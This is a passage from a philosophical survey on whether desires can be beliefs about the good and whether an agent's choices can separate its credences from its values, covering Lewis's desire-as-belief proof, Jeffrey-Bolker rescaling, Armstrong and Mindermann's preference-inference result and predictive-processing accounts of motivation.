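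Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that most versions of causal decision theory still lead to the contradiction. Some causal theorists calculate the expected value of an act within each hypothesis about what causes what, and then average over the hypotheses. Williams considers an agent that is already certain which hypothesis is true. The weights this agent uses to calculate expected value equal its ordinary conditional credences, so Lewis's proof still applies. He gives a parallel argument about the version that uses objective chances.

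Only one version of decision theory that Williams examines lets the thesis survive, and he thinks it gives dangerous advice. It weights outcomes by the probability of statements such as "if I played, I would win". Suppose you are offered a game in which you toss a fair coin a huge number of times. You go to hell if every toss lands heads, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one sweet. On some leading accounts of such statements, "if I played, the coin would not land heads every time" is true, so this version gives no weight to the risk of hell and recommends playing. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the case of Ann and Bob is as much a problem for a two-grade causal thesis as for the original, because saving both friends would still produce about twice as much value as saving one.

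Williams prefers a different objection to Lewis. Conditionalisation tells an agent what to believe after learning something, but it does not follow that an agent could learn any given proposition and nothing else. "A or Å" combines a fact about the town with a claim about value. In practice the agent would also learn that the adviser had said it, and perhaps why. Perhaps any such evidence would also change the agent's other views about value. That suspicion is reasonable, but a defender who relies on it must explain which propositions can be learned alone. Byrne and Hájek offer two further replies: that the proof applies only to agents far more idealised than any real one, and that decision theory cannot express what Hume's opponents believe.

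### Whether Invariance fits Jeffrey's theory

Bradley and Stefánsson attack the proof more directly. They argue that Invariance contradicts the theory in which Lewis stated it. Jeffrey understood desirability as the value of a piece of news. News that is certain in advance, such as "either it will rain or it won't", is no news at all, so its desirability should stay constant, and Jeffrey set it at zero. Writing T for any such truth, his formula gives

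V(T) = V(B) × P(B) + V(not B) × P(not B).

As the agent becomes certain of B, the last term disappears and V(B) approaches V(T). Suppose surviving the day is always worth 100 more to you than dying. If you have an even chance of surviving, the news that you will is worth 50, and the news that you won't is worth −50. If your chance is 99%, these figures are 1 and −99. Once you are certain you will survive, the news that you will is worth 0. Learning B has therefore changed V(B). Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire only what they do not already have.

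How much this damages Lewis depends on which values we hold fixed. Williams sets out the theory with a fixed value for each complete possible world. Surviving could then be worth 100 and dying 0, whatever their probabilities, and Invariance would hold. The value of T would rise from 50 to 99 as your chance of surviving rose from 50% to 99%. Both methods put survival 100 above death, so they recommend the same choices. Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that one could reinterpret Jeffrey's framework to let the value of T vary. They have shown that Lewis's premise conflicts with Jeffrey's reading of desirability, but not that it conflicts with Jeffrey's formula.

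Lewis also argued for Invariance. A complete possibility, he wrote, includes a full account of what is good, so the agent can evaluate it by that account and ignore its own opinions. He imagined a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He gave that possibility almost no credence, but he would have to rate it highly. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a possibility complete in this sense would have to include an evaluation of its own goodness, and that someone can believe that rain would be good without accepting such self-evaluating propositions.

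Bradley and List show how to do without them. They describe each possible world by a pair of states, one covering all the non-evaluative facts and the other covering what is good, and apply "is good" only to factual propositions. If the agent treats the two states as independent, the thesis and Invariance are consistent for every factual A whose goodness is a purely evaluative matter, and they stay consistent whatever facts the agent learns. But this independence rules out factual evidence about final values, so the agent never changes a purely evaluative belief because of a factual discovery. Learning about the physiology of fish could change its view of fishing, but not its view of pain. If facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List would give up Invariance, because learning that A is true may then rightly change how good A seems.

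Giving up Invariance does not rescue the simple thesis, even apart from Ann and Bob. If V(A) always moves to V(T) once the agent learns A, then by the thesis the agent's credence that A is good must move to that same number, whatever A is. A doctor who learned of an epidemic would then have to be exactly as confident that it was good as she would be about a cure if she learned that one had been found, and no ordinary meaning of "good" allows that.

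Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the content of value claims must change. Broome's formula with fixed grades of goodness would bring Invariance back, because learning A never changes a credence that is conditional on A. They therefore let the agent's current desirabilities determine which worlds belong to each grade. When good news becomes certain, the worlds in which it is true drop to a lower grade, but none of them changes places with another in the ranking. On this reading the expectation thesis follows from Jeffrey's theory. It is also compatible with a graded form of desire as belief:

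V(A) = Σ g × P(A is good to degree g).

So Bradley and Stefánsson reject every version with only two grades of goodness, including the causal one and the one in which "good" depends on the speaker. They defend the versions with many grades, as long as the grades can shift. Someone who believes in objective value can accept this if the ranking of worlds is objective but the numbers are not, much as moving the zero on a thermometer does not change the order of temperatures.

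### Why the thesis leaves the grounding of values open

Lewis thought that if believing certain propositions necessarily brought desires, some of those propositions would presumably be true, and they would be objective ethical truths. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the propositions might all be false. They add that the equation doesn't determine what "good" means. A subjectivist can read Å as "A would satisfy my considered desires", and may well think that a rational person wants things to the degree that she expects them to satisfy her. If Lewis's proof worked, it would count against the subjectivist's view as much as against belief in objective value.

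Humeans about motivation don't have to reject the thesis either. It describes a requirement of rationality, which people violate whenever they want something they know to be worthless. A Humean can accept that a rational person's desires match her beliefs about the good, as long as desires and beliefs remain separate states.

Piller thinks the proof rules out too much, which suggests that something is wrong with it. An egoist thinks that a rational person wants whatever she believes is best for herself. According to decision theory, a rational person who works out which option has the highest expected utility will want to take it. Both views connect a belief to a desire, and Lewis's proof would rule out both connections. Piller's diagnosis is that degrees of goodness are themselves expectations, so they change with the evidence, as a lottery ticket becomes more valuable once it has won. The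 nephew can be certain that Agatha's death would be good to degree 2/3 and later, after hearing of a recession, be certain that it would be good to degree 0.

An agent can satisfy any of the surviving versions with almost any final values. Caligula satisfies the graded thesis if he is certain that suffering is good and wants it accordingly, and a kind person satisfies it with the opposite belief and a matching desire. If reason required desires to match beliefs about the good, a mistaken belief would produce a mistaken desire, and evidence against the belief would be a reason to change the desire. But whether an agent could ever get such evidence would still depend on its prior credences about value, which the thesis does not constrain.

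## Proofs that choices do not separate beliefs from values

Lewis takes an agent's credences and desirabilities as given and proves a result about how they must be related, but an observer usually has to infer them from the agent's choices. Several proofs show that the same choices fit many different pairs of credences and utilities, and some people conclude that an agent's beliefs and values are not two separate things. If that were true, it would make little sense to ask whether values are more arbitrary than prior beliefs.

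### Two agents and an umbrella

Suppose an agent thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to this agent in the rain and 2 in the sun, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 5 in the sun. A second agent thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, but values each outcome in the rain half as much as the first agent does.

| | Credence in rain | Utility in rain | Utility in sun | Expected utility |
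|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent carries the umbrella | 1/2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| First agent leaves it | 1/2 | 0 | 5 | 5/2 |
| Second agent carries the umbrella | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| Second agent leaves it | 2/3 | 0 | 5 | 5/3 |

The second agent's expected utilities are two thirds of the first agent's, and the same is true of any other act. If wearing a raincoat is worth u to the first agent in the rain and v in the sun, its expected utility is (u + v)/2 for the first agent and (2/3)(u/2) + (1/3)v = (u + v)/3 for the second. The two agents would therefore make the same choice from any list of acts. The same holds for credences other than 2/3. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.99 in rain would make the same choices if its rain utilities were the first agent's divided by 99.

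Watching the agents learn does not separate their beliefs from their values either. Suppose both think a certain barometer reading is three times as likely before rain as before sun. When they see it, their credences in rain rise to 3/4 and 6/7. Carrying the umbrella is now worth 5 to the first agent and 20/7 to the second, and leaving it is worth 5/4 and 5/7. Both values for the second agent are now 4/7 of the first agent's, so they still agree about what to do.

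The choices do show that both agents would rather have an umbrella than not if it rains, and no rescaling of this kind can reverse that preference. But an observer can't tell how much of an agent's concern about rain comes from expecting it and how much from minding it.

Jessica Taylor gives a general recipe for building such pairs, which she calls belief/value duality. Pick any fact about the world, double the agent's credence in every possible world where it is true, and halve the utilities there. In symbols, let k(w) be 2 in those worlds and 1 in the rest, and let N be the number that makes the new credences add up to 1. Then

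P′(w) × U′(a, w) = [P(w) × k(w) / N] × [U(a, w) / k(w)] = P(w) × U(a, w) / N.

Every act's expected utility changes by the same factor, 1/N, so the ranking of acts does not change.

Taylor's version attaches utilities to outcomes, and it works only if each outcome specifies whether the chosen fact is true. Suppose the agent might win $10 on a rainy day or on a sunny one, and the outcome in both cases is "has $10 more". That outcome has only one utility, so we cannot halve it for rain without also halving it for sun. We can if the outcomes are "has $10 more on a rainy day" and "has $10 more on a sunny day". Outcomes described fully enough to isolate a final value will usually include such facts, which is a problem for anyone trying to discover an agent's final values.

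### Savage's axioms

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage found a way to derive a single set of credences from an agent's preferences. In his theory an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and two of his axioms prevent the rescaling. One requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state. The umbrella agents violate this axiom if the outcomes are just "has an umbrella" and "has no umbrella", because they prefer to have an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun.

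The other axiom concerns bets. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that Savage tests whether an agent considers two events equally probable by asking which one they would rather bet on. The axiom requires that the answer not depend on the prize. But someone who considers rain and sun equally likely might prefer to win a taxi ride if it rains and an ice cream if it is sunny. Savage's test would then suggest that they think rain is more likely when the prize is the taxi ride, and that sun is more likely when the prize is the ice cream.

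An agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms maximises expected utility for exactly one set of credences, as long as each outcome has the same utility in every state. People have objected to both the axioms and this condition.

An obvious objection to the axioms is that many things are worth more in some states than in others. Savage's defenders can build the difference into the outcomes, so that the agent values "being dry in a downpour" instead of an umbrella. But Savage also needs constant acts, which produce the same outcome in every state, and no act can make someone dry in a downpour on a cloudless day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Gaifman and Liu (2018) got essentially the same result with only two constant acts. This requires much weaker assumptions about the agent, but an observer must still find two outcomes whose value to the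 agent does not vary between states.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane raised a deeper problem in 1990. Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, the credences an observer infers from its choices depend on what the observer assumes about its values. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen next month if the yen is strong and 200 if it is weak, and an agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the yen is strong and one that pays $1 if it is weak. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent either way will infer that it has a credence of 1/2 in each. Another observer might assume that a yen is worth the same either way. The first ticket pays the equivalent of 100 yen and the second 200, so this observer will infer that the agent considers a strong yen twice as likely, with a credence of 2/3. Only one set of credences fits each assumption, and the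 agent's choices do not show which assumption is right.

More information about preferences can separate an agent's beliefs from its values. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind 1983) adds the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability for each state, and requires them to be consistent with its actual preferences. Suppose we ask the umbrella agents what they would do if the chance of rain were 40%. For the first agent, carrying the umbrella would be worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 and leaving it 3, so that agent would carry it. For the second, carrying the umbrella would be worth 2.4 and leaving it 3, so that agent would leave it. The answers reveal which agent is which, but they describe what an agent would prefer if it had different beliefs, so someone who thinks that only actual choices count as evidence will not accept them.

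### The complete class theorem

Credences can also be derived from a weaker requirement than Savage's. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied rules for choosing actions based on observations. He called a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Carrying a broken umbrella, worth 0 in the rain and 2 in the sun, is not admissible, because leaving it at home is worth 0 and 5.

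The complete class theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, an agent could reach any admissible rule by maximising expected utility with some prior. With two states, rain and sun, we can draw each rule as a point whose coordinates are its utility in each state. If the agent may choose between rules at random, the available points fill a region with no dents. An admissible rule lies on the upper right edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the relative weights of the two states, which form a prior when scaled to add up to 1.

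So an agent that merely avoids wasteful rules will behave as if it had credences. But the theorem takes the utilities as given. For the first umbrella agent, carrying the umbrella is best at any credence in rain above 1/3. If we halve the rain utilities, it is best at any credence above 1/2. The same rules are admissible in both cases, because admissibility depends only on how rules compare within each state, not on how a unit of utility in the rain compares with one in the sun. Without that second comparison, an observer cannot tell which prior the agent has.

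### Jeffrey's theory and the Bolker transformation

Jeffrey's theory has no separate outcomes or states, so we have to infer an agent's credences from how the agent ranks pieces of news. Suppose someone has lost a ring and would be equally happy to find it in the kitchen or in the car. We can test whether they consider the two places equally likely by adding a less welcome possibility, that the ring is gone for good. "It is in the kitchen or gone" is better news than "it is in the car or gone" only if they think the kitchen is more likely than the car. The theory's impartiality axiom requires this test to give the same answer whatever third possibility we use, as long as it is not exactly as welcome as the first two.

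The test compares the probabilities of only those propositions that the agent likes equally. It doesn't say how likely the agent thinks it is that the ring is gone. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s how much freedom this leaves. If credences P and desirabilities V fit an agent's preferences, so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d) and V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d),

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true:

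- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking the right way up
- cV(T) + d = 1, which makes the new credences add up to 1
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A that the agent ranks, which keeps every credence positive

The ranking survives because the difference between two new desirabilities is

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × (V(A) − V(B)) / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)],

and this always has the same sign as V(A) − V(B).

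Suppose the ring's owner thinks there is an even chance of finding it, and assigns a desirability of 0.5 to finding it and −0.5 to losing it forever. If a = c = d = 1 and b = 0, the credence that they will find it becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the desirability of finding it becomes 1/3. The credence that it is gone forever becomes 0.25, and the desirability of losing it becomes −1. We can describe the owner as unsure, and as pleased by finding the ring as they would be upset by losing it. We can also describe them as fairly confident of finding it, but three times as upset by losing it as they would be pleased to find it. Both descriptions rank every combination of these possibilities in the same order.

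The kitchen and the car stay equally likely, because the credences of equally desirable propositions are multiplied by the same amount. By the second condition, anything that is neither good nor bad news keeps its old probability, so the owner's credence that a fair coin will land heads stays at 1/2 if they don't care about the coin. Preferences therefore leave the agent's credences undetermined only on matters it cares about.

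Preferences do fix the credences completely if there is no limit to how good or how bad news can be for the agent. Any c other than 0 would then make some credence negative, so c must be 0, which means d is 1 and P′ equals P. Jeffrey found a necessary and sufficient condition for preferences to be like this, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque" and notes that nobody has clearly explained which preferences meet it.

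Other theories get tighter results because they use more data. Savage's agent has to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as a coin toss deciding tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey lets the agent keep its actual beliefs about what causes what, which seems a real advantage, but its preferences then don't fix its credences. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, calls this kind of uniqueness "weird". He also points out that impartiality is what allows preferences to come from probabilities and desirabilities. Without impartiality, an agent could satisfy the theory's other main condition, that "A or B" ranks between A and B, and still have no credences that fit its preferences.

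### Events as arrows

Demski's *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* presents a geometrical picture of this result that Scott Garrabrant worked out from an observation by Vladimir Nesov. It multiplies each event's probability by its desirability to get Q(A) = P(A) × V(A), and draws the event as an arrow from the origin to the point (P, Q). If two events cannot both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows, because both P and Q add. An event's desirability is Q/P, the slope of its arrow, so rotating all the arrows by the same angle preserves their ranking, provided none of them passes the vertical.

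Demski's example is a choice between two paths, in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The agent also gives itself an even chance of taking either path. Rotating the arrows anticlockwise by 30° and rescaling the credences so that they add up to 1 gives:

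| | P before | V before | P after | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Taking the left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Taking the right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The figures in Demski's list are correct before this rescaling, apart from small rounding differences. The only error in the commentary is the difference between the two paths in Right World after the rotation, which is given as 0.9 but is 1.51 − 0.06 = 1.45. The agent still goes left, so the error does not affect the argument.

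The rotation is a case of Bolker's transformation, with a = d = 1 and b = −c = tan 30°, about 0.58. The angle can't reach 45°, because the credence that the agent takes the left path in Left World would then fall to zero, which would break the third condition.

After the rotation, the agent behaves as if going left were evidence of being in Right World, with a probability of about 0.75, though nothing in the story explains this connection. One reader objected that an agent that has not yet decided should treat its choice as independent of which world it is in, which would rule out the rotated credences. Demski accepts that the correlation is strange but thinks it follows from Jeffrey's axioms, and that theories like Savage's are "cheating" when they exclude it. Isaac Levi would reject an earlier step, because he thinks it makes no sense to assign probabilities to acts one is choosing between.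 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites replies that these probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

Another reader compared the rotation with a standard tool in finance. Suppose a slump and a boom are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth twice as much to investors in a slump, when they are poor. They will pay twice as much for a ticket that pays $1 in a slump as for one that pays $1 in a boom. For convenience, traders describe these prices as if a dollar were always worth the same and the slump had a probability of 2/3, called the risk-neutral probability. They know that slumps are not actually that frequent. The prices alone do not separate how likely investors think a slump is from how much they value a dollar in one, but records of past slumps can help to.

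### When the agent may be irrational

All the agents so far maximise expected utility, which limits how much their choices leave unclear. An observer might not be able to tell from Caligula's choices how likely he thought a conspiracy was, but could tell that he ranked other people's suffering above their happiness. If the observer cannot assume that Caligula is rational, his choices no longer establish even that ranking.

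In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a machine can't work out what people want just by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function, which states how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. To rule out limited data as the cause, they assume that the machine already knows exactly what the person will do in every situation. It still can't recover the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the behaviour from the reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

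Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey, except when she forgets. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry and is a little absent-minded. The same behaviour also fits these descriptions:

- She wants nothing, and acts this way whatever she wants.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, including forgetting her umbrella, and she always succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to do anything except what she does, and she always chooses what she wants least.

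Preferring the simplest explanation, as Solomonoff's prior does, gives little reason to reject the three odd descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same measure of simplicity, program length, for a planner and reward function together. A program that produces such a pair needs only a short extra step to compute the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of the three descriptions can be built from the behaviour in a few more lines, so they are all close to the simplest possible.

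The sensible description also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the woman wants to get wet and is systematically bad at it. Reversing both her wants and her planning takes only a short program, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either description. More observation cannot help, because both descriptions predict her behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible description could be the shortest in a contrived programming language, but they think any reasonable language can express their basic operations briefly. They also conjecture, with good support but no proof, that the sensible description is more complex than the odd ones. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's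 irrationality would have to include many details like this. It would also have to specify which of several conflicting standards of rationality to use, since people from different cultures disagree about which choices are reasonable, and the same person's view sometimes changes from one occasion to another.

People can guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. For example, nobody thinks that a beginner who loses at chess was trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rationality not learned from observation. They present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about them even if behaviour does not reveal it, and knowing it would not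 show that they ought to want it. Their result looks more like the problem of the priors, where all the evidence fits several hypotheses and something other than evidence has to decide between them.

### From what observers can tell to what the agent is like

These proofs show that someone who sees only an agent's choices cannot fully separate its credences from its utilities without further assumptions. Demski goes further and suggests that the picture of rotating arrows makes probability and utility look "inextricably intertwined, and meaningless in isolation". He thinks the picture also makes it more natural to regard probabilities as a measure of how much an agent cares about each world, a proposal Wei Dai leans towards.

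The stronger conclusion needs another premise. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes the orthodox view of Savage and Jeffrey, which treats preference as the fundamental concept of decision theory and credences and utilities as ways of representing it. If having a credence is just having certain preferences, and an agent's preferences fit two sets of credences equally well, then there is no fact about which set the agent has. The premise that credences are nothing more than preferences is a philosophical view, and none of the proofs establishes it. Easwaran prefers a different starting point, though he does not claim to have refuted the orthodox one.

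Three simple programs that decide whether to carry an umbrella show why the premise matters. The first stores a credence of 1/2 in rain and the utilities 6, 2, 0 and 5. The second stores 2/3 and the utilities 3, 2, 0 and 5. The third stores only the first program's products of credence and utility, which are 3 and 1 for carrying the umbrella and 0 and 2.5 for leaving it, and adds up each pair. All three always make the same choices. They also learn alike, because after the barometer reading the third program can multiply its two rain entries by 3. The first two programs store beliefs and values separately, so a programmer could change one without changing the other, but the third has no separate entries for them. An observer could discover this difference by reading the code but not by watching the programs choose.

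Reading a brain is harder, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that any reading needs assumptions about which parts count as wanting and which as planning. But some evidence about credences may not come from choices between acts. *Measurement of subjective probability* describes ways to measure belief through relations between belief states. If the two umbrella programs also have credences about a fair coin, the first program's credence in rain equals its credence in heads, and the second program's credence in rain is higher than its credence in heads. A person can make the same kind of comparison without caring about rain or coins. A strict behaviourist could reply that reporting the comparison is another act, which might serve some odd purpose. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat even a preference as a judgement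 that explains choices, not as the choices themselves.

Some of the alternatives may also differ only in notation. *Realism and representations in decision theory* considers replacing a credence p with 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. An agent can make the same choices as before with these numbers if it multiplies each outcome's utility by the new number, subtracts that utility from the product, and adds up the results. For the first umbrella agent, carrying the umbrella then scores (5.5 × 6 − 6) + (5.5 × 2 − 2) = 36, nine times its expected utility of 4. The agent has not become more confident of rain, just as a room does not get warmer when we read its temperature in Fahrenheit. A change from 1/2 to 2/3 on the same scale looks like a real difference, at least in an agent that uses the same credence for several purposes. If it rains on half the days, an agent with a credence of 2/3 will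 be overconfident about rain both when it forecasts the weather and when it decides whether to pack an umbrella. A mechanism that learns from failed forecasts could correct the credence without changing the agent's dislike of getting wet.

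## Models in which a desire is a prediction that resists revision

A programmer can store an agent's beliefs and values separately, but brains may not be built that way. Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy that try to explain perception and action with predictions alone. If they succeed, an animal's wish to be warm is a kind of belief. We then have to ask why the animal revises some beliefs when evidence contradicts them, but keeps this one and looks for shelter when it is cold.

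### Prediction, error and precision

On these theories, higher areas of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones. The lower areas send back the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes two ways to remove an error. The brain can revise the prediction, as it does in perception, or move the body so that the prediction comes true. The distinctive idea of active inference is that action works in the second way.

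Precision, the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or a signal, determines which of these happens. Formally, precision is the inverse of the variance. A thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 1 degree has a precision of 1, and one with a standard deviation of a third of a degree has a precision of 9.

Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 °C and the senses report 35 °C. If the prediction has a precision of 9 and the signal a precision of 1, the best estimate is

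(9 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 10 = 36.8.

The estimate has hardly moved, and it is still 1.8 degrees above what the senses report. Shivering or putting on a coat can remove that error. If we swap the precisions, the estimate is

(1 × 37 + 9 × 35) / 10 = 35.2,

and the prediction has given way, as an ordinary belief about the weather would. On this account, someone who wants to be warm expects to be warm, and holds the expectation so firmly that the body changes before the expectation does. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call such expectations optimistic priors, because the agent expects outcomes that are good for it, such as a full stomach.

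However, high precision only slows the revision of a belief. Suppose the agent conditionalises on repeated readings of 35, treating them as independent measurements of a fixed temperature. After n readings its estimate is (9 × 37 + n × 35) / (9 + n), which falls to 35.2 after 81 readings. By this arithmetic, someone who fell into a cold lake would eventually expect to be cold and lose the urge to climb out. A prediction can work as a lasting desire only if something protects it from revision. Its precision might be so high that no realistic run of evidence could shift it, or the usual rule for learning might not apply to it.

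This protection also matters in the equations of active inference. In Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, the push to act depends on the remaining error multiplied by the precision of the signal. After one reading, the push is the same in both versions of the example, since 1 × 1.8 = 9 × 0.2, but it then fades more slowly for the agent with the precise prediction. After ten readings, it is 0.95 for that agent and 0.20 for the other.

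### A car that expected to reach the top

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues wanted to show that an agent could behave well without representing reward, value or utility. They used the mountain-car problem, a standard test for programs that learn to act. A car in a valley has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

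The experimenters first made the problem easy by adding forces to the simulated landscape that would carry the car to the parking place. They tuned these forces until the car's long-run position was close to the one they wanted. They then put the agent in the car for 16 trials. On each trial they gave the car a random push and kept the agent from acting, so it could only learn how the car moved. It came to expect that a car in the valley would back away from the goal, gather speed and end up at the top.

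Then they removed the helpful forces, switched off the agent's learning and let it act. Whenever the car left the expected path, the agent had a prediction error, which it could reduce by accelerating or reversing. It backed up the far slope, climbed the hill, and used a little force to keep from sliding down again. A simulated wind hardly affected the car, because the agent did not expect wind and so acted to cancel its effects.

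Here too, the car's behavior depended on the precision of what the agent had learned. As the experimenters lowered that precision, the car first rocked back and forth until it had far more momentum than it needed, then wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally did not move at all. Friston and colleagues compare this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease. They suggest that the brain chemical dopamine may signal precision, whereas most researchers think it signals errors in predicting reward. The simulation shows that their suggestion is coherent, but it is not evidence about how dopamine works in the brain.

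The simulation shows that an expectation can function as a goal, but this expectation could not change because the experimenters had switched off learning. They remark that it would have been interesting to watch the agent adapt to its new surroundings. If they had left learning on, every early failure to climb the hill could have counted as evidence against the expectation that was supposed to get the car up it.

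### Where the expectations come from

The car's goal came from the experimenters. Friston and colleagues accept this, writing that "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". They also concede that someone could accuse them of doing all the hard work when they designed the training landscape. In another simulation, they made an agent expect to move along a Lorenz attractor, a looping path from chaos theory, and it did so in surroundings where it would otherwise have come to rest. An agent of this kind will pursue whatever it firmly expects, so the mechanism restricts the content of final values no more than a utility function does.

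According to the theory, nobody has to choose an animal's goal. A kind of animal exists only because its members stay within a narrow range of conditions; a fish, for example, soon dies out of water. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* concludes that an animal does not have to learn which states are surprising, because they are part of what defines it. Evolution would then have supplied the expectation of a body temperature near 37 °C as an innate value prior.

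Klein (2018) objects in *What do predictive coders want?* that this answer conflates existing with being well adapted. An environmental change could make an animal sterile without shortening its life. That would be an evolutionary disaster, but the animal could still occupy all the states it expected to occupy. A theory that derives values from continued existence therefore has trouble explaining reproduction, let alone why people risk their lives for a cause.

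Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, name further sources of precision. Repeating an action can make the expectation of it precise, which is how habits form. Children take on expectations from parents and peers. A hunger striker's social or political expectations are temporarily more precise than their expectations about food. People also adopt goals more readily when they are reducing their prediction errors faster than they expected.

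These causal factors might explain how the hunger striker came to care more about her cause than about eating, but whether she is right to do so is a different kind of question. Bayesian theories usually justify a credence by the evidence for it, but here the expectation drives action only because the evidence has not changed it.

### The dark room

People find a dark, silent room unbearable after a while. If the brain's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, such a room should be ideal, because hardly anything happens in it that the brain could predict wrongly. Critics call the task of explaining this conflict the dark room problem.

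Friston and colleagues had already replied in 2009 that going to a dark room is a fair description of going to bed. They argued that nobody can stay there for good, because dehydration or low blood sugar will eventually produce surprising states. But hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction for someone who stays: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An accurate prediction of starvation produces no error, so it gives an agent that only minimises error no reason to get up.

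The standard answer uses a technical sense of "surprise", which Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. The surprise of a sensation is

−log P(sensation | the agent's model).

An agent cannot usually calculate the surprise of a sensation, because it would have to consider every possible cause of that sensation. It can instead minimise free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. Surprise depends on the agent's model, which includes what the agent expects of itself. If a person's model gives sitting in a dark room a probability of 0.01, the surprise of doing so is about 4.6 (using natural logarithms), however dull the darkness is, whereas for an animal whose model gives it a probability of 0.9, the surprise is only about 0.1. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the example of a bat,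 which might expect to spend long periods in a dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some of these expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration, can be innate.

Sun and Firestone grant that this gets the agent out of the room, but worry that it could be used to explain any behaviour. We could equally say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to a dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by reinforcement, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. When Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then explained nothing.

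Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that ordinary psychology is no better off, since it says that people act charitably because they want to. They think their theory is testable because, once we specify an organism's body, its surroundings and its initial expectations, its behaviour must follow from its attempt to minimise error over the long term. That seems a fair defence if someone can specify the initial expectations before seeing the behaviour. We can do this for body temperature, because physiologists know the range in which people survive, but nobody has shown how to do it for dancing.

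Proponents of these models also cite evidence that optimistic expectations affect the body and motivation. Placebos relieve pain when people confidently expect them to, and the effect reaches the spinal cord. Depressed people seem to be both more realistic and less motivated. These findings fit the theory, but a Humean can accept them too, since someone who expects to fail has less reason to try, however much they want to succeed.

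In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the room to meet every bodily need. People would presumably still leave. The theorist can say they also have optimistic expectations about seeing friends or going on hikes, but Sun and Firestone ask what makes these expectations optimistic. A feast with friends appeals to most people, but an ascetic might prefer a day of solitary meditation. We apparently have to know what a person wants before we can tell which predictions are optimistic for them. A defender could drop the word "optimistic" and say only that some predictions are very precise. This would avoid the circularity but leave unexplained why those predictions are precise and others are not.

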